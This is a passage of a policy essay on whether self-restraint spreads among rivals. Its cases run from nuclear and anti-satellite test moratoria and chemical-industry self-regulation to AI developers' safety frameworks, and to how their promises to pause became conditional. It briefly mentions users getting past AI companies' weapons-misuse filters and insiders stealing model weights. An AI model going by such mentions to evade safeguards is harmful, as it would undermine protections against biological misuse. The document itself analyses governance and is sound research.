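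The norm came under heavy strain in October 2025, when President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis". The energy secretary said within days that this did not mean nuclear explosions. But in February, AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported that a senior official had called the country ready for low-yield tests. Kimball's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2026) says that an American planning document from the same month set the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out Trump's order. It adds that the weapons laboratories have confirmed every year that they have no technical or military need for explosive tests.

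The American case rests on an accusation that China secretly tested a device in June 2020 with a yield equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT, roughly 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb's. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the treaty were in force, but it isn't, partly because the United States has not ratified it. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect tests that a country has tried to muffle (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

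Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian military to prepare options for testing. His spokesman said that Russia would keep to its moratorium but would test if the United States did, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. In terms of the threshold models, Russia has announced that it will abandon restraint after a single departure, if that departure is by the United States. As of late September, Russia still claimed to be observing its moratorium.

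Governments have also been selective about whom they criticise. The VCDNP (2026), a disarmament institute in Vienna, noted in April that non-aligned countries had condemned any move to resume testing but were reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification. It expected them not to criticise China on the basis of American claims.

### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving a cloud of debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up to their target from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. By then, countries had carried out 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since 1968, producing more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).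 Such debris can stay in orbit for decades. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that more than 2,500 of the 3,500 trackable pieces from a Chinese test in 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later.

The United States gave up very little. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and the new promise matched its implicit policy since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the country depended heavily on satellites and so had an unusual interest in preventing debris. It also noted that the wording still allowed tests that did not destroy a satellite, such as firing at a simulated target. A violation would be hard to hide because many countries and companies track objects in orbit.

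Canada made the same promise in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). South Korea's representative urged others to "join the relay". All 27 EU members had joined by August 2023, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* (2023). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts 34 countries that followed the United States.

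None of the 34 states that joined the pledge had ever destroyed a satellite. Only China, India, Russia and the United States had, so the pledge covered only one of the four critical states, both when it began and after the 34 joined. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

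Russia and China have long proposed a different rule, a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States opposes their draft, partly because it would not cover the ground-launched missiles that both countries have tested. Russia and China object that the American pledge lets the United States keep a weapon it has already shown to work, and each side prefers the rule that would restrict the other more.

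No country appears to have destroyed a satellite with a missile between the Russian test and the end of 2025. This is weak evidence that the pledge has influenced Russia, China or India, because there were only four such tests between 2007 and 2021, and at that rate four years would pass without one about a third of the time. Military competition in space has meanwhile moved to weapons that the pledge does not mention. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes Trump's order of early 2025 for a missile defence system that includes orbital interceptors.

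### Small steps that invite a reply

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for such gestures in the early 1960s, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Hostile states tend to see each other's offers as tricks, so Osgood wanted one of them to show its sincerity through its conduct. It would announce a small concession in advance, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in a way of its choosing. It would then carry out the concession visibly and on schedule, and continue for a considerable time even without a reply. Each step had to be small enough to leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival reciprocated, the next step could be larger.

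GRIT is a way to build trust between two enemies, whereas a norm cascade depends on pressure from a group. The strategy that did best in the race experiment's model was to start safe and then copy the opponent. A state using GRIT instead keeps its first concession in place for a while after its rival ignores it, on the assumption that suspicious rivals need time.

The standard example is Kennedy's announcement on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy's pledge was consistent with his objection to moratoria without inspection, because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. Both sides also went on testing underground, so neither gave up much. According to Russia Matters,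 a website on Russian affairs, the two governments consulted informally before announcing the concessions of this period. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both of them, and may have mattered more than the method of making a concession first.

An even faster exchange took place in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts. In the same speech he announced the test moratorium that France and the United States followed with their own in 1992.

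The 1985 moratorium is evidence against GRIT. Gorbachev announced it in advance, invited a response, accepted foreign monitors and continued for a year and a half, yet the United States did not reciprocate. The moratorium was a bigger step than Osgood recommended, but the more serious problem was probably that GRIT assumes the rival is acting out of fear. The Reagan administration wanted tests for its own purposes, which reassurance could not change. In the terms used by Askell and her co-authors, GRIT can help players in a stag hunt trust each other, but trust does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Nixon's renunciation is a weaker test of GRIT because the Soviet Union could not reliably verify that he had carried it out.

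### What separates the successes from the failures

These histories seem to show that restraint spread most easily where the leader gave up little, and that wide adoption did not bring in the most important rivals. Readers can check both conclusions against the six attempts in the table.

| First move | Cost to the leader | Could rivals check? | Response of critical rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Low, after a test series | Yes, for large tests | All stopped by November, until 1961 |
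| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | No | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and broke it |
| American atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low, since underground tests continued | Yes | The Soviet Union signed a treaty in eight weeks |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Nearly 19 months of tests | Mostly | The United States kept testing |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1991 | Higher, if it lasted | Yes, except for very small tests | The United States stopped in a year, China in five |
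| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | Yes | Russia and China refused |

How much the leader gave up explains less than the first conclusion implies. The leader gave up little in four of the six cases, and the results ranged from a treaty in eight weeks to two decades of cheating. Even the number of adopters is not closely related to the leader's sacrifice. The nuclear powers gave up more under the test ban than the United States did with its anti-satellite pledge, yet 71 states signed the ban on the first day, in September 1996. Most of them had no nuclear weapons to test, just as most of the countries that copied the anti-satellite pledge had no anti-satellite missiles. The followers' sacrifice is therefore the better guide, and more states join when it is small, as the threshold models would predict.

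The other conclusion holds for anti-satellite tests and essentially for biological weapons, but nuclear testing contradicts it. France and China stopped after the other nuclear powers had, while most of the world was pressing for a treaty. France even cut short a series it had begun. Pressure was probably not the only reason, since both countries had by then obtained much of the data they wanted. The order of events also matters. The Soviet Union and the United States, the two most important states, stopped nuclear testing before there was a treaty for the rest of the world to sign. With anti-satellite tests, the 34 followers made their promises first, and this did not make it easier for Russia or China to stop testing.

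Whether rivals could check compliance seems to have mattered at least as much as cost. The worst violation involved biological weapons, where outsiders could see nothing, and the present dispute over nuclear tests concerns explosions too small for monitors to identify with confidence. Many limits on AI resemble the biological case, because rivals cannot see inside a company's data centres.

The six attempts are a small and biased sample. Historians write more about gestures that produce a treaty than about those a rival ignores, which tend to be forgotten. Gorbachev's failure of 1985 is well known largely because of what he did later. Some states also restrain themselves without announcing it. Britain gave up its biological weapons programme years before Nixon gave up the American one but did not publicise this, so its example could not have shown anyone that a major power could manage without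 such a programme.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, reports virtually no evidence that rivals reciprocate American restraint on nuclear weapons and missile defence. That claim is too sweeping given the exchanges of 1963 and 1991, although each followed an upheaval that could have led both sides to show restraint without an American example. To estimate how often restraint spreads, researchers would need a list of every announced halt, compiled before they looked at what the rivals did.

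## Industries and professions that restrained themselves

Scientists and companies have also limited their own work. They resemble AI developers more than governments do, because they compete for customers, staff and credit with rivals who could continue the work they give up. Their restraint has usually followed a scare that affected a whole field at once, so it is hard to tell how much of it any one leader inspired.

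### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA, and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, for advice, and in April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July, asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on some experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

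Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a breach could have gone undetected. Full compliance is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the experiments, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main splicing method, signed the letter. Biologists also had little to gain from a secret result, since scientists earn credit by publishing, whereas an AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how it trained it.

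In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, had already set up an advisory committee in October 1974. The committee first met immediately after the conference, and in 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces to Asilomar. A scientist who ignored the precautions could then lose a grant. Companies did not depend on grants. Congress considered extending the rules to them but never did.

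The moratorium delayed biologists by a few months but didn't stop them from preparing to make money. In November 1974, while it was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Berg's group made its request before there was an industry to resist it, whereas AI developers already have investors and customers who lose something with each month of delay.

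### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry restrained itself after it had become large and unpopular. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered when careless ones had accidents. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

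In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member companies to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all, but it set no targets for results. Its pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

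*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by the difference between its actual emissions and their estimate of what a plant of its size and branch of the industry would normally emit.

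Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members' rate of improvement did not increase. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members most, by drawing attention to them.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, though they were more confident that the programme had not helped. Members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies, a test that relied mainly on companies that had joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

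Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that few companies had changed their membership status, and that a company might join because it was already finding pollution hard to cut. They dealt with the second problem by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether a plant would be a member. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant is then more likely to be in the programme, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. In the final version of the study, published in 2013, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel nearly four years of the average plant's progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. The final estimate for pollution per employee was an increase of 15.1%, but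 estimates in an earlier draft ranged from no effect to an increase of 9%.

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents, by a main estimate of about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69% of the total. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. A likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If so, companies used what they learned from each other where it also served their own interests.

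### How a weak standard attracts poor performers

A programme that anyone can join and nobody checks is most useful to companies with something to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it as one of three basic problems of self-regulation, along with moral hazard, where companies relax once they have joined, and free riding, where companies stay out but benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

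Suppose that outsiders rate companies out of 100 for care but cannot tell the members of a programme apart, so they give every member the group's average. Three companies deserve 90, 60 and 30. If they all join, outsiders rate each of them at 60. The best company leaves, because it could prove its quality by itself at a cost equivalent to 20 points and still have 70. The average of the remaining two is 45. If inspectors instead admitted only companies that deserved at least 60, the average would be 75 and the best company would stay. The worst would have to improve or stay out. An AI safety framework that a company can publish without an outside check carries the same risk.

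King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because the programme was compulsory for all members of the association. Most of the 1990 participants had presumably joined the association for other reasons before the programme existed. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left. Moral hazard fits the record at least as well, because membership gave companies some protection from criticism whether or not they improved.

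The usual reply is that inspection and sanctions can solve both problems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recommends impartial checks, often by third parties, and direct penalties for companies that break the rules. He warns that an association that punishes its own members may violate antitrust law, a problem that a regulator or an independent certifier can avoid. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that he was sceptical of self-regulation but also thought the problems solvable (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

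Responsible Care followed part of this advice by making certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but the auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can have the right procedures and still pollute. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council reports banner year for Responsible Care program* credited the programme with lower emissions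 of some kinds and fewer injuries among the more than 150 companies that took part in 2023, though such totals cannot show what those companies would have done without it.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Inspection seems to have worked much better in American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found serious inadequacies in how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected plants, and concluded that the regulator had sometimes favoured the industry's convenience. Within a year the companies that ran the plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It began with an annual budget of $11 million and planned to inspect every participating plant each year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

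The standard account is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the plant operators, because another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against nuclear power and closed all their plants, however well each company ran its own. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every operator also has to contribute if the damage from an accident at anyone's plant exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says the operators created the institute because they discovered it after Three Mile Island.

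The inspectors included people who had run plants and knew where problems were likely to be. The institute grades each plant and privately shares the grades with all the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face the people who would help pay for an accident. The grades can also affect the cost of insurance. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says that a plant outside the institute would be nearly impossible to insure.

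If an operator refused to improve, the institute could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had done so twice, and that the commission once ordered a shutdown as a result. The threat let the institute keep most of its criticism private, which presumably made plant staff more willing to admit mistakes.

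Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter federal inspection and safety requirements alongside the industry's reforms, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the institute caused. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, because the whole industry joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is typical of programmes in industries with few companies. It would arise in AI if every frontier developer adopted the same safety programme at about the same time.

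### Facial recognition and the police

Within four days in June 2020, three large technology companies announced limits on their sales of facial recognition. Civil liberties groups had warned for years that the technology could lead the police to arrest the wrong people. Protests against police racism had also spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May. EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) covers the three companies' announcements together.

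IBM moved first and made the broadest commitment, telling Congress on 8 June 2020 that it would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software to anyone. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its tool, Rekognition, and called for regulation. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*).

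The protests pressured all three companies, but had been going on for about two weeks when IBM acted, and the other two followed within three days. IBM's example therefore probably affected at least the timing of their decisions. It was also easy to follow, since none of the three was a major supplier of the technology to the police, according to The Nation Thailand's *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020). The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of* noted that IBM's work in the field was already minimal.

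The specialists, Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, did much more of this business and went on selling to the police. Giving up police customers would have lost them a large part of their income, and few consumers had heard of them or could boycott them. The police could still get the technology, and mistaken arrests continued. In 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union sued over two of these arrests, in Maryland and Florida, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

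Outsiders could not easily tell whether the three companies had kept their promises. BuzzFeed News' *Amazon, IBM, And Microsoft Won’t Say Which Police Departments Used Their Facial* reported that none had disclosed how many police departments used their tools. Amazon's first announcement referred to "police use", but Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the company's terms and found that by 26 June the moratorium covered only criminal investigations. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find images of weapons, explosives and nudity. Amazon replied that the moratorium applied only to the face comparison feature and that nothing suggested a breach. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee has alleged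 in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to police in the United Kingdom, which Amazon denies.

Amazon has nevertheless formally kept its moratorium for more than six years. It extended the moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, and the terms of AWS, its cloud computing business, still included it in 2026, with an exception for finding missing people. The terms also set conditions, such as trained staff and public disclosure, for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. These conditions would be unnecessary if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, so it presumably allows use by agencies that are not police departments.

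Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition never covered armies. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in early 2024, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. AWS replied that it could not see how customers used its services. If so, it would also struggle to detect a police department that broke the moratorium. Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, reports that a group of Amazon workers responded by petitioning the company to end such sales to Israel, so staff pressure has outlasted the protests of 2020.

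Microsoft's condition remains unmet because Congress has not passed a national law. On 25 September 2026, members reintroduced a bill that would forbid federal agencies to use biometric surveillance without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). IBM's pledge turned out to depend on the words "general purpose". In 2023 the company took a contract to build a biometrics system, including facial recognition, for Britain's Home Office, and maintained that this was consistent with its pledge.

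### Shared blame and penalties

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Cost of restraint | Who shared the blame for a failure? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Usually, once results were published | Seven months' delay to some experiments | Biologists in the field | Loss of standing, later loss of grants |
| Nuclear operators' institute, 1979 | Yes, through inspections | High, but regulated prices helped to cover it | All operators, who also shared the bill | Loss of insurance, shutdown by the regulator |
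| Responsible Care, 1989 | Partly, through reports to the government | Low, since each company set its own targets | The whole industry | None in practice |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | Rarely | Low for the three that pledged | Mainly the famous companies | Bad publicity |

Chemical companies and nuclear operators both feared a rival's next accident, but only the nuclear operators seem to have changed much. Companies that fear for a shared reputation have a reason to join a programme but less reason to do what it asks, because a chemical company could benefit from the industry's better image while others did the work. A nuclear operator that tried this would have had to fool experienced inspectors and then explain itself to its insurers. The facial recognition specialists had little shared reputation to protect, since their customers wanted the product that the protesters objected to.

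The evidence that inspected programmes succeed is weaker than the evidence that uninspected ones fail. Researchers could compare Responsible Care members with non-members because many companies stayed out and the government collected emissions data from both groups. Nobody has been able to make a similar comparison for the biologists' moratorium or the nuclear institute, and either might look less effective if someone did.

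Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and each has reason to fear that one company's disaster would bring strict regulation on them all. But most electricity companies of the 1980s had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. AI developers have no such protection from competitors. A law that made all developers share the cost of damage done by any one developer's models would give them more reason to inspect each other. The Price-Anderson Act suggests that they might want something in return, since it also limits how much the nuclear industry can be made to pay.

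## Written AI safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have copied one kind of restraint from each other, at least on paper. One company had published a safety framework by September 2023, and twelve had by December 2025. Over the same period, the leading developers weakened the frameworks' most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a dangerous model whatever their rivals did.

### From one framework to twelve

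The idea for these frameworks came from outside the AI companies. In 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers adopt sets of if-then promises, which it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked METR for its advice. Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on US government rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

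| Date | Step | Companies | Convened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments to the White House | 7, then 8 in September and Apple in July 2024 | US government |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 | Nobody |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 1 | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 1 | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16, and 4 more later | British and South Korean governments |
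| December 2024 | Chinese AI safety commitments | 17 | A Chinese industry alliance |

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they set. This promise did not depend on what other companies did.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy ten months after the deadline. The other eight included IBM, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories.

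Twelve is probably the last count that mostly reflects voluntary adoption. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one now may be doing so only to comply with the law.

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024. These covered testing, security, transparency and safety research, but did not include naming a point at which a company would stop. Zhipu AI, one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's list, makes GLM-5.3, the model that is close to Anthropic's best at exploiting software flaws.

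### Was it a cascade?

The speed at which developers adopted these policies is the best reason to think that self-restraint spread among rivals. In August 2024, the first edition of METR's survey compared three policies, and 16 months later the survey compared twelve. Twelve out of 20 signatories is also well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third. The policies also resemble each other. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and the dangers they name most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

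There are also some signs that adopters put pressure on each other. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised Anthropic's tests as too weak to rule out a dangerous ability to do AI research. The Seoul commitments attracted companies beyond the original sixteen, as Magic and NVIDIA joined later.

However, governments can explain much of this. They gathered the companies at Seoul and set the deadline, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the month of the Paris summit. Companies that meet a deadline together may be responding to each other, to the host governments or to both, as with the states that met Canada's date for signing the mine ban.

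Joining was also easy, because each company wrote its own framework, chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, much as chemical companies did under Responsible Care. METR's twelve policies do not all cover the same dangers. Cohere's covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved the related risk of persuasion out of its framework in April 2025. This looseness may have helped frameworks spread, as Krook and True would expect.

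A more burdensome practice has also spread, though less widely. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says that some other companies have introduced similar ones for biological weapons. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and irritate customers, so a company has less reason to add them for show. They are better evidence of changed conduct than a published document, although each company also has its own reasons to avoid helping a terrorist, regardless of what its rivals do.

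It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced other developers' frameworks. Anthropic says its September 2023 policy encouraged others, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. But METR was promoting the same idea, the White House had obtained its first commitments two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, and the British government asked leading developers for such policies ahead of its AI safety summit in November 2023. The order in which companies acted is not enough to separate these influences. Anthropic probably led some companies to adopt frameworks sooner by showing that a company could work under one, but they might well have written them anyway. The best evidence would be what OpenAI was planning before September 2023.

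### Whether companies kept their commitments to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the sixteen companies that made the American commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

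The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen scored nothing on this commitment, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that does not fit the scores it reports for individual companies.)

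Early signatories did better than late ones:

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

The type of company probably explains the difference between the two 2023 groups better than the date they signed. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Some of the later signatories largely do not develop models, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. The difference would also fit a pattern in which the first companies believed in the commitments and later ones joined mainly for acceptance, as some states may have done with the mine ban, but the two groups signed only two months apart.

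The scores measure what outsiders could see. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero for weight security, though secrecy about security can be sensible. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it already had a commercial reason to do. Wang and colleagues cannot say how much the commitments changed what companies did, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence of compliance.

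Nobody had arranged to monitor the commitments or to publish the results, so outsiders could hardly reward a company for keeping its word.

### How the promise to stop became conditional

Under its first policy, Anthropic would not excuse the danger of its own models by pointing to other companies' models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It also committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" already in place, which were mainly security against theft, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

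The policy allowed for an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by developing AI recklessly, Anthropic might loosen its own rules, but only in consultation with governments.

In 2023 Anthropic promised more than METR, which invented the idea, had asked for. A passage from METR's original proposal, reproduced in *responsible scaling policy v3*, suggested that a developer might continue its work if it thought rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

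By May 2025 Anthropic had added an exception of its own in a footnote. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's lists of changes for March and May 2025 do not mention the footnote, so it probably dates from the rewrite of October 2024. In its summary, the October version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

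Google DeepMind introduced a similar condition in February 2025, in the second version of its framework. The company presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some companies used them. Its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI followed in April. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the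 clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence.

Anthropic was also relaxing smaller promises. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped this rule in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, it decided that these did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters, and that a few employees added little to it. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but Fazal and Gunitsky describe norms weakening at their edges in this same way, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its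 rules because they were mistaken or because they were inconvenient.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It would also publish a plan of safety goals, which it described as public goals and not "hard commitments". The only remaining promises to delay were conditional and applied to highly capable models.

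In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic added that it remained free to stop in other circumstances. According to the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the new wording adds no obligation.

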